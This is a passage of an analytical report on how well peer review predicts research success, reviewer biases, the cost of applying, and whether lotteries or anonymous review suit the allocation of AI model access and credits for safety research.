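Lauer, Danthi and colleagues, in *Predicting productivity returns on investment* (2015), examined how well reviewers' rankings predicted the success of 6,873 grants that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded over 30 years. They counted a grant as successful if it led to a paper in the top tenth by citations. According to Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, the rankings had an "area under the curve" of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This means that if you picked one successful and one unsuccessful grant at random, the reviewers would have ranked the successful one higher about 52 times in 100.

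In the same year, Li and Agha reached a more favourable conclusion in *Big names or big ideas*, finding that NIH grants with better scores produced better results. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of their paper, gives the sample as 130,000 successful applications.

The two findings are compatible. In a sample of 130,000, even a slight tendency for better-scored grants to do better will stand out from chance, but it may help little in choosing between two good proposals. Kent (2016) explains in *Peer review appears to be a poor predictor of impact* that the results of Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), who analysed more than 100,000 grants, suggest that scores can't separate very good proposals from excellent ones. A systematic review of 105 studies, which Wang also cites, called grant review a weak predictor at best.

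The samples in Lauer's study and in Li and Agha's contain only funded grants, which may make reviewers look less accurate than they are. A funder has scores for every applicant but sees results only from the winners, so the comparison leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected, perhaps rightly. Suppose scores and results were correlated at 0.5 across all applicants, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both followed a bell curve and the funder supported the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among the winners would be only about 0.26.

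Other distortions can bias the results in either direction. Funders sometimes support a proposal that scored below the funding line because an official sees something special in it. If the official is right, a low score will appear to predict a good result. Funders may also renegotiate a project after the review, so the funded work differs somewhat from what the reviewers scored.

Extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act partly got around this problem by briefly letting the heart institute fund 165 projects that had missed its usual cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no statistically clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. The lower-ranked projects were shorter and cheaper, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none. Still, the result gives little support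 for a sharp line between proposals just above the cutoff and those just below it.

### What became of rejected papers

Conferences are better than funders for testing how well reviewers predict success, because authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 for seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. This is some evidence that reviewers distinguish poor from middling work better than good from excellent. The most cited rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

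Wang compared selection rules using papers rejected by ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it turns down. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, and supposed that the organisers could accept a few more. One rule gave the extra places to the rejected papers with the highest average scores, while another gave them to rejected papers drawn at random.

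Wang measured a paper's success by its citation percentile, which ranks it against all submissions from the same year by citations in the first two years. With places for 10% more accepted papers, selection by average score beat the lottery by 6.63 percentile points. The 95% interval, a range of plausible values for the true gain, was 4.11 to 8.66. With places for only 1% more, the gain was 10.69 points, but that estimate was less precise.

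A gain of 6.63 points is real but modest. Citation percentiles among the rejected papers had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 26 points, roughly four times the gain. If the percentiles roughly follow a bell curve, a paper chosen by score would get more citations than one chosen at random about 57 times in 100.

This lottery was cruder than those most funders use because it drew from every rejected paper, with no minimum standard. Wang's result shows that scores can separate near misses from typical rejected papers, but not that they can rank the near misses against one another.

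### One reviewer's enthusiasm

Wang mainly set out to test the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging reviewers' scores screens out unusual ideas whose merit one well-placed reviewer can recognise. The argument is appealing in AI safety, where researchers disagree about which problems matter.

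To look for this effect, Wang ranked the rejected papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer ranked highest. With 10% more places, this rule did 1.12 points worse than the lottery, with an interval from −3.58 to 1.02, so there was no clear difference. Selection by average score beat it by 7.75 points.

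Wang's second check gave a similar result. It paired papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had any score high enough for acceptance. Across the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. Ranking papers from most to least reviewer disagreement, or the reverse, did not clearly beat the lottery either. An earlier study of grants, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, also found no link between disagreement and citations, but it covered only the 227 winners among 2,063 applications, which left out most proposals with a single champion because they had lost.

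None of the reviewers in Wang's data had a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one might use it based on knowledge that scores don't capture. Wang also compared average citations, while the case for golden tickets rests on a few exceptional successes. A lab could still try golden tickets, but it should not assume that a lone high score identifies a strong proposal that the other reviewers missed.

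### Missing records and the limits of citations

Wang could not find usable citation records for 3,214 of the rejected papers, or 30%. Almost all the gaps are from 2022 onwards, when between 39% and 45% of the records are missing. Papers without a record may still have been published or cited. Wang searched by hand for 150 of the papers that could not be linked to any later version, and found a definite match for eight, a possible match for 107 and none for 35.

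The advantage of average scores holds under several assumptions about the missing papers. If they all had the lowest possible citation rank, the gain over the lottery would be 9.88 points. If they did as well as the average rejected paper with a record, it would be 5.05. The finding about lone supporters is less secure. Without assumptions about the missing papers, following the lone supporter could do anywhere from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better. These data can't rule out the possibility that the missing papers include most of the excellent work that reviewers overlooked.

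Even complete records would be a poor measure of value for AI safety. Citations show how much other researchers used or discussed a paper. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations miss its adoption in industry and its influence on public policy, which are two of the main ways safety research does good. A researcher with early access might find a way to make a model assist in a cyberattack and report it privately, and the developer might fix it before release. That work could prevent serious harm and never be cited, while a popular test that developers learn to pass without making their models safer could collect hundreds of citations.

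Papers on crowded topics also tend to get more citations, because more researchers are there to cite them. But a safety programme may want to support questions that few others are studying. Citation results are therefore only weak evidence of whether reviewers would pick the most useful safety projects.

### How far review beats chance

Review does better than chance when the applications vary widely in quality. The NeurIPS committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as random choice would have produced, and Wang's average scores beat a lottery even among papers that had already failed. A lab that drew 100 names at random from all 1,000 applicants would ignore useful information.

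The claim is much closer to the truth for applications that have already passed a competent screening. Reviewers of these applications agree little with each other, and their scores are at best weakly related to later citations. That weakens the case for strict ranking, but it does not prove that a lottery would do better. Even weakly related scores carry some information, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knew exactly how scores related to quality would never gain by adding chance.

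It is unclear how well these results apply to AI access. Applications for credits are usually much shorter than the Australian grant proposals, which were 70 to 120 pages long. Shorter applications give reviewers less information, but Graves and colleagues thought they might improve agreement among reviewers, who would have less to absorb, and proposed an experiment to test this.

A lab could run a similar experiment with little extra reviewing by sending a random tenth of its applications to a second set of reviewers. With 1,000 applicants, it would review 100 twice, but only about ten of those would win a place, too few to show how often the second set of reviewers would choose different winners. Even with more than 40 acceptances per committee, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the true overlap could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. The lab would learn more by comparing the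 two sets of scores for all 100 applications and by combining the results of several rounds.

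## Whom reviewers favour

Random disagreement between reviewers can get a good proposal rejected, but its author may be luckier next time. Bias disadvantages the same people, or the same kinds of idea, in every round. A researcher with a 20% chance each time has a 67% chance of winning at least once in five rounds. If bias cuts the chance in each round to 10%, the 67% falls to 41%.

Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a bias they share. If every reviewer takes half a point off applications from little-known institutions, the average of ten scores will be half a point too low, just as a single score would be. The best test for such a bias is to show reviewers the same work with different information about who wrote it.

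### Famous names and institutions

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe such a test at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups of 121 and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations.

Tomkins and colleagues then compared papers that the second group had rated equally. Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable score from the first group by 1.63. An author at one of the world's top 50 computer science universities multiplied them by 1.58, and one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 20% chance of a favourable score, an author at one of these companies would raise it to 34%. The two groups' average scores did not clearly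 differ, which suggests that names led reviewers to favour some papers over others rather than to score more generously overall.

Reviewers had also chosen which papers they wanted to read. Those who could see names asked for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The same could happen at a lab whose staff pick applications from a shared pile.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the average of two blind reviews, and the two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, such a noisy measure would miss some of the difference, and the missed part would be included in the estimate of bias. The experiment also ended before the conference made its final decisions.

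Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had everyone review the same paper, which avoided the problem of measuring quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people who had agreed to review before learning of any author.

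| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The effect is very large, but few competitions include both a Nobel laureate and a newcomer, and the result comes from one paper. In a separate part of the experiment, the invitation named the author. Reviewers who agreed to read a paper they knew was Inoua's judged it less harshly, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically clear, but Smith's advantage remained. Newcomers would not get this protection at a lab that assigns applications to its staff, because the staff can't decline applications from unknown researchers.

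An author's institution alone may matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. They varied only the authors' affiliation, which was a prestigious US university, a less prestigious one, or a less prestigious university abroad. Across the disciplines, any effect on the rating was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Only two of 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, and one of those went against the prestigious university.

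The scientists in that survey knew their answers had no real consequences, and Nielsen and colleagues accept that real decisions might produce larger effects. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that every reviewer marks down work from every unknown university. A famous person's name carries more information than an affiliation, and reviewers may respond to it more strongly.

Personal ties can also influence reviewers. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* (Cox and Montgomerie, 2019) cites Swedish medical grants, where applicants affiliated with a committee member had success rates about 15% higher. Personal ties are a particular risk in a small field such as AI safety, where a lab's reviewers may have trained, employed or written papers with many of the applicants.

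### Unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers can also be biased towards certain kinds of work, regardless of who proposes it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues describe an experiment in a medical school's competition for research ideas. They had 142 accomplished researchers each score 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. The proposals were anonymous and averaged about six pages.

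Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. Controlling for the proposal and the evaluator, scores were 0.86 points higher when the evaluator's expertise was most distant from the proposal than when it was closest, compared with a typical spread in scores of 2.6 points. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the difference in expertise very probably caused the difference in scores. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests, and think that experts notice more flaws.

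This severity becomes a bias only when some topics get closer experts than others. A lab whose reviewers mostly work on interpretability could mark interpretability proposals more harshly than proposals on AI's social effects, even if no reviewer preferred the second subject. Assigning equally close experts to each proposal would help, as would comparing scores only within a topic.

The most novel proposals also scored worse. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate, which ignores this curve, puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel. This part of the evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random. The analysis adjusted for the applicant's publications,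 the subject and the proposal's format, but very novel ideas may also fail more often.

Other evidence on novelty is mixed. *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022) found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals, and novel papers had more citations after one year. Unlike grant reviewers, though, journal reviewers already know whether an unusual idea produced a result. Wang cites the review of 105 studies as finding that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. Wang also cites Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) for evidence that reviewers of grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) appear to penalise researchers who change direction.

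Access to a new model is valuable partly because it lets researchers try things nobody has tried. If reviewers of AI safety proposals behave like the medical reviewers, a safety programme that ranks strictly by score may fund many variations on established tests and few new ones. However, none of these studies tested reviewers of AI safety proposals, so they can't show how much those reviewers would mark down novel proposals.

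### Race and gender in health grants

Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win NIH research funding. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) report in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* that the gap has persisted. Reviewer bias is one possible cause, but differences can also arise at several other steps.

Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018), in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, found that the racial and ethnic gap in awards narrowed when they took applicants' publication histories into account. That does not make the review process fair, since earlier disadvantages may have limited what a person could publish.

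Another factor is how the NIH divides its budget. Black applicants more often proposed topics with low success rates. According to Nakamura and colleagues, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) traced those low rates mainly to differences between the NIH's separate institutes, rather than to reviewers disliking the topics. Some institutes fund about 10% of applications and others nearly 30%. A lottery inside each institute would not change that difference.

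Reviewers' scores also differ by race. *NIH peer review* (2020) examined 46,226 applications and found that reviewers' marks on separate criteria fully accounted for the racial gap in their overall scores. Reviewers were not adding a further penalty in the overall score, but their marks on the criteria could still be biased. Two of the NIH's criteria are the investigators and their research environment, so reviewers must consider who is applying and where they work.

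Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, tested the effect of race and gender directly. They made versions of 48 real NIH proposals that differed in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or white man or woman, and 412 scientists reviewed three proposals each. The names made little or no difference, and the researchers concluded that any bias in initial review must be negligible.

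William Cox, one of the researchers, explained the result in UW–Madison's *Study: No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews* by saying that people show less bias when they have plenty of information, take time to think and must account for their decisions. NIH reviewers write long justifications of their scores. Anthropic asked alignment researchers for only a few sentences in 2024, which gave its staff far less to read about the project than about the person. The NIH result may not carry over to such short applications.

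Women's success seems to depend largely on what reviewers judge. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) reports that women apply for fewer grants than men and request less money, but succeed about as often unless the review focuses on the researcher's quality. From 2015 to 2020, women submitted between 34% and 38% of applications for the European Research Council's starting grants and succeeded at the same rate as men. In the conference experiment, Tomkins and colleagues found no clear effect for papers with a female author, but they did find an effect against women when they pooled their result with earlier experiments.

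A programme can reduce this risk by giving the project more weight than the applicant's record. Anthropic's AI for Science program counts credentials towards scientific merit. It could instead use them only to check whether a team can do the work, then rank the qualified teams by their proposals alone.

### Reviewing without names

In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute went further and hid names altogether on proposals to use the Hubble telescope. Telescope time resembles access to a restricted model more closely than grant money does, because the hours are limited and researchers can't buy them elsewhere. In the first round under the new rule, proposals led by women succeeded slightly more often than those led by men, after years in which men had done better.

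One round is weak evidence, and comparing results before and after a change can mislead. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2001, and its share of papers with a female first author then rose. Tomkins and colleagues note that the share also rose at comparable journals that had not changed their policy, so hiding names may have received more credit than it deserved.

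Nakamura and colleagues ran a controlled test for the NIH. They took 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar earlier scores and other characteristics, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Three reviewers scored the original of each application, and three others scored a version without the applicant's name and institution. On the NIH scale, 1 is best and 9 is worst.

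| Applicants | Average score, original | Average score, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing names cut the racial gap in scores by about half in both comparisons, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores barely changed. The narrowing was statistically significant in a secondary test with the random group, but not in the planned test with the matched group.

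The experiment can't separate two explanations for the result. White applicants may have lost an advantage that their reputations had given them. Or parts of their applications may have stopped making sense, because they had written them for readers who would know who they were. A leading expert in a technique, for example, might leave out the details and rely on reviewers recognising the name. If the second explanation is right, applicants would soon learn to write fuller proposals and the gap would return.

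An applicant's institution mattered more than race in these reviews. After adjustment for other characteristics, applications from the fifth of institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse, while the racial difference was about 0.13 points. Part of the institutional difference may reflect differences in the proposals themselves, since poorer institutions can offer less help and equipment.

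Even after redaction, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of applications. Staff needed two to eight hours to redact each application and another two to four to check it, so a lab with 1,000 applications would need between 4,000 and 12,000 hours of staff time. Redaction would take far less time if applicants left their names out of the proposal from the start, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

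If applications are anonymous, the rule should apply to everyone. When a large physics publisher encouraged authors to submit anonymously but let them choose, more prestigious authors were less likely to do so, according to *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*. If anonymity is optional, reviewers could come to treat a missing name as a sign of a less prestigious author.

Reviewers lose useful information when they can't see an applicant's record. An ambitious plan may be credible only if the team has done similar work. Nakamura and colleagues point to a two-stage review, in which reviewers first judge the science without names and consider the applicant only afterwards. This would suit AI labs, which have to identify and vet applicants. One group of staff could check identities while another scored anonymous proposals. But anonymity would do little to protect unusual ideas. The medical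 evaluators marked down the most novel proposals without knowing who had written them.

### Bias before the draw

Goldberg and colleagues note that supporters often cite reviewers' bias as a reason for using lotteries. But reviewers usually decide who enters the draw, so how much bias remains depends on how much of the selection the draw replaces.

Suppose that half the lab's 1,000 applicants come from well-known institutions and half from little-known ones, and that the two groups are equally good. Scores follow a bell curve in each group, but reviewers give the well-known group an undeserved advantage of 0.57 standard deviations, the effect that Tomkins and colleagues estimated for top universities. The table shows how many of the 100 places the well-known group would win on average, both with the full advantage and if hiding names removed half of it.

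| Rule | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top 100 scores | 74 | 62 |
| Tie-break lottery: take the top 70, then draw 30 from the next 90 | 73 | 62 |
| Threshold lottery: draw 100 from the top 400 | 64 | 57 |
| Full lottery | 50 | 50 |

The tie-break lottery makes almost no difference, because biased scores still determine 70 winners outright and who enters the draw for the rest. A threshold lottery removes more of the bias, but far from all of it. Hiding names and then taking the top scores does about as well in this example, and it keeps whatever information the scores contain about quality. A lab that cares mainly about bias against unknown applicants should therefore try anonymous review first, and can add a threshold lottery if it wants a more even result. Only the full lottery removes the bias completely, but it also ignores quality.

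A draw helps novel ideas more than anonymity, which does little for them. In a threshold lottery, though, the threshold must be low enough that reviewers don't reject unusual proposals before the draw. Goldberg and colleagues suggest another approach for funders that estimate a range of quality for each proposal. If experiments have shown roughly how strong a bias is, the funder could account for it when setting the range. A very original proposal might then get a range that extends further upwards, and so qualify for the draw even if its average score would have excluded it.

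Even a full lottery can favour one group if its entry rules do. In the same example, a rule that excluded half of the applicants from little-known institutions would leave 250 of them and 500 applicants from well-known ones. A fair draw would then give the well-known group two-thirds of the places on average, more than it would win in the threshold lottery when reviewers can see names.

Eligibility rules in current programmes could exclude some researchers even if a lottery chose the winners. If OpenAI allocated its academic subscriptions by lottery among those who qualify, independent researchers would still be excluded, and so would an academic returning from a long illness or parental leave without a recent paper. If Anthropic allocated its team plan by lottery, doctoral students would still depend on their supervisors.

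Some entry rules are necessary for vetting, and an institutional affiliation is quick to check. But affiliation is only a rough sign of trustworthiness, so a lab could also accept other evidence, such as published code, a reference from an established researcher or a record of responsible work with an earlier model. If the lab requires recent publications, it could allow a longer period for applicants who have taken leave. Before the draw, it can count how many applicants each rule excludes, and from which groups, to see whether the rule reintroduces the bias that the draw was meant to prevent.

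## What applying and reviewing cost

Even if reviewers picked the best projects without bias, merit review would take time that researchers could have spent on research. Applicants spend most of that time, and most of them get no award.

### Hours and working years

*Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) reports that applicants bore 85% of the total cost of awarding grants in the 2009 round of Australia's main medical research funder. It also describes a survey of the 2012 round, which estimated the time spent on proposals at 550 working years, worth 14% of the funder's budget. Only 21% of the proposals succeeded. *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* notes that 435 of the 550 years were spent on proposals that failed.

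Applying also takes a lot of time elsewhere. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists for *To Apply or Not to Apply* and found that an average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and colleagues another 55. In *Can't We Do Better?*, Schweiger (2023) found that a new proposal in Austrian energy research takes about 50 working days, and that applicants together spend about 300 working days for each project that wins funding. These are applicants' own estimates, and people who dislike the system may exaggerate.

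Spending more time on a proposal did not clearly improve its chances. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relationship between time spent and success, and the Australian survey suggested that ten extra days would raise the chance of success by 2.8% at most. These comparisons don't prove that effort is useless, because researchers with weaker ideas may work longer to make up for them.

Reviewing takes far less time than writing. In the German teaching fund, Luebber and colleagues found that applicants and their collaborators spent about 72 hours on a full proposal, while a reviewer spent 1.89 hours reading it. Even so, *How much would each researcher receive* cites an estimate that reviewers for the UK Research Councils spent a total of 192 years assessing applications in 2005/06.

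### Why scarcity increases the waste

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a grant round as a contest in which applicants choose how much effort to put into their proposals. More effort takes time from research, and because the number of awards is fixed, it improves an applicant's chance of winning mostly at other applicants' expense. If everyone spends twice as long on their proposals and the ranking stays the same, the same people win and the extra time is lost to research.

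In mathematical terms, an applicant whose project has scientific value *v* chooses a proposal strength *x* to maximise

*v* × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

Here *η*(*x*) is the chance of winning and *c*(*v*, *x*) is the value of the research the applicant gives up to write the proposal. The applicant recovers a share *k* of that value because writing sharpens ideas. Gross and Bergstrom set *k* at one-third and assume that a good idea is easier to write up convincingly than a poor one.

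In the simplest case, reviewers never make mistakes, so applicants with weak projects know they would lose and don't apply. The others must all meet the same standard, which rises until the weakest winner gives up as much as the award is worth. The table applies this reasoning to Gross and Bergstrom's baseline figures, in which projects are worth between 0.25 and 1 and the most valuable are the rarest. Waste is the research that all applicants give up, minus the third they recover.

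| Share of projects funded | Average value per award | Average waste per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Greater selectivity improves the winning projects, but the effort wasted on proposals grows faster. Reviewers' mistakes reduce this waste somewhat because leading applicants gain less from perfecting a proposal. In Gross and Bergstrom's simulations with imperfect reviewers, the net gain still shrank as awards became scarcer.

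In a threshold lottery, effort beyond the qualifying standard doesn't improve an applicant's chances. If the lab funds 100 of 1,000 projects by drawing from the best 400, each qualifying applicant has a one-in-four chance of an award. The standard is lower than if the lab picked the top 100, so four times as many people write serious proposals, but each is willing to put in only a quarter as much effort as if qualifying guaranteed an award. The net gain per award is 0.27, the same as if the lab had 400 places and funded them all. Compared with picking the top 100, the lottery reduces project value by 0.16 and waste by 0.28.

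The size of this advantage depends on numbers that Gross and Bergstrom chose for illustration, not from data. They also leave out the effort of reviewing and assume that applicants know the odds from experience, which may not be true of a new credit programme. When they add prestige or promotion to an applicant's reward, the waste grows, and a very selective programme can do science more harm than good. A $1,000 credit probably brings little prestige, but access to an unreleased model might bring much more.

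### The value of writing a proposal

The case for a lottery is weaker if writing proposals is itself useful research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) cites a survey in which scientists said that 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. That is close to Gross and Bergstrom's one-third, but Myers also counts the benefit to everyone else. If an hour of proposal writing costs an applicant $50 and produces ideas worth $60 to society, encouraging more writing is worthwhile. In Myers's simplest model, where all applicants are equally good, a contest beats a lottery whenever this effort benefits society more than it costs the applicant.

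Myers also analysed how 2,640 US professors planned to spend their time. After accounting for expected funding, those who planned to spend more time raising money did not plan to spend clearly less time on research. This is consistent with proposal writing being partly research. However, these were forecasts, and only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey.

The value of writing a proposal for AI access depends partly on what the applicant can do with it if rejected. Someone who has designed a test of a public model can pay to run it or adapt it to an open model, but a detailed plan for studying a restricted model may be useless without access to that model.

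### When review is worth its cost

If five people each spend ten hours applying for a $1,000 credit award, and their time is worth $50 an hour, they use $2,500 worth of time, or 2.5 times the award's value. If the award were $50,000 and the applications took no longer, that time would be worth only 5% of the award. People would probably work harder for the larger award, so the table also includes a 40-hour application.

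The illustration assumes that two reviewers spend half an hour each on the ten-hour application, that three spend two hours each on the 40-hour one, and that their time also costs $50 an hour. The alternative, a draw with a one-hour form and no reviewers, costs five applicants $250 in total.

| | $1,000 award, 10-hour application | $50,000 award, 10-hour application | $50,000 award, 40-hour application |
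|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' time | $2,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Reviewers' time | $250 | $250 | $1,500 |
| Extra cost compared with a draw | $2,500 | $2,500 | $11,250 |
| Extra cost as a share of the award | 250% | 5% | 22.5% |

If a project drawn at random is worth what its credits cost, reviewers of the $1,000 award would have to find one 3.5 times as valuable to cover the extra cost of the ten-hour process. For the $50,000 award, the project would have to be 5% better than a random draw with the ten-hour application and 22.5% better with the longer one. If reviewers could reliably find projects 10% better than a random draw, the ten-hour process would cover its extra cost for awards of $25,000 or more.

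Research may be worth much more than the credits it uses. If it were worth ten times as much, the reviewers of the $1,000 award would need to improve on the draw by only 25%. They could also spend five minutes on each one-hour form instead of reviewing it fully. This would cost about $21 per award and might be enough to remove the plainly unsuitable applications before a draw.

### Applications written with AI

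AI makes proposals easier to write, and some researchers now submit far more of them. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in one round. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who began drafting with AI also produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background.

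The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before. The projected success rate is 4.8%, down from 8.8%. AI may explain some of the increase, but Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) points out that the ERC had also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of two to seven, and that applications from outside the European Union had grown. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by only 3.9% in the latest year (ERC, 2026).

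Good writing is also becoming a weaker sign of a good project. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to accompany better papers, but AI use has reversed the relationship. Job applications offer more direct evidence of how selectors respond. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelance website that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. If grant reviewers respond the same way, they will pay more attention to past publications and institutions, which would favour applicants who are already well known.

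*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same website to simulate a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Grant reviewers judge a research plan as well as a cover letter, so they might lose less information.

Direct evidence from grants is limited. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated AI use from word patterns in proposals from two large US universities. At the NIH, the same applicant's chance of funding was about four percentage points higher on proposals that used more AI, but the study found no such link at the US National Science Foundation. AI may not have caused the difference, since researchers might use it more on proposals that were stronger anyway.

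Proposals with more AI use were also closer to recently funded work. This similarity does not seem to be only stylistic, because having AI rewrite older abstracts barely changed how distinctive they were. A safety programme could therefore have fewer unusual ideas to choose from, whether it uses reviewers or a lottery.

AI may not save applicants time. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, a tool that halves the work needed for a proposal of any given strength saves no time, because everyone spends the freed hours making their proposal stronger. Similarly, when Australia's medical funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it. If AI makes every proposal about as polished as it can be, applicants may instead compete by sending more proposals or doing more preliminary experiments.

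### Reviewing with AI

Funders can also use AI to read the extra applications. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six open models on 2,267 recent UK applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with the scores of final funding panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf suggests that AI might replace one reviewer or help identify the weakest proposals, but not replace the final panel. All six models were small and much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, which might do better.

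CRANE, an academic network, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE agreed to look again at every application, according to the same publication's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). UKRI is being more cautious with its own grants, and plans to run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made.

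If an AI lab screened applications with its own public model, applicants could run their drafts through the same model and revise them until the score improved.

### If applying costs almost nothing

A lottery saves effort because applicants gain less from polishing their proposals further. If AI has already made polishing nearly effortless, a lottery saves less, and a very easy application form can attract people who barely want the award.

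Suppose entering a draw for a $1,000 credit takes ten minutes, worth about $8. Anyone who values the credit at its full price would then gain by entering if their chance of winning were better than about one in 120. With 100 awards, up to 12,000 people might enter, though fewer may be eligible or hear about the draw. If all 12,000 entered, their combined time would be worth about $100,000, as much as all the credits. If only 1,000 of them had serious projects, a full lottery would give that group only about eight of the 100 awards.

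Merit review would avoid that result only if reviewers read all 12,000 applications, which would take 12,000 hours at two half-hour readings each. Drawing 1,000 applications at random before review would save most of that work, just as the German fund's lottery cut estimated costs by about two-thirds. But the draw would not raise the share of serious applications, so only about 83 of the 1,000 would be serious.

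Luebber and colleagues found that applicants and their collaborators spent almost 11 hours on even the German fund's 1,500-character expression of interest. If the survey respondents were typical, the 6,033 people who submitted one spent about 65,000 hours in total, nearly twice the time spent on the 461 full proposals that followed.

### Entry limits, verification and short forms

The lab can curb repeat applications by limiting each researcher's entries. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma", in which each researcher gains by submitting more proposals, but everyone would save time if they all agreed to submit fewer. If the lab's 1,000 applicants each sent five proposals instead of one, each applicant's chance would stay at about one in ten, but reviewers would have to read 5,000 proposals.

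NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year from each lead investigator. It expects the limit to affect relatively few people, so the limit may stop someone from sending 40 applications without reducing the total number much. A credit lottery could allow only one entry per person and count collaborators as entrants, so that a team can't enter the same project several times.

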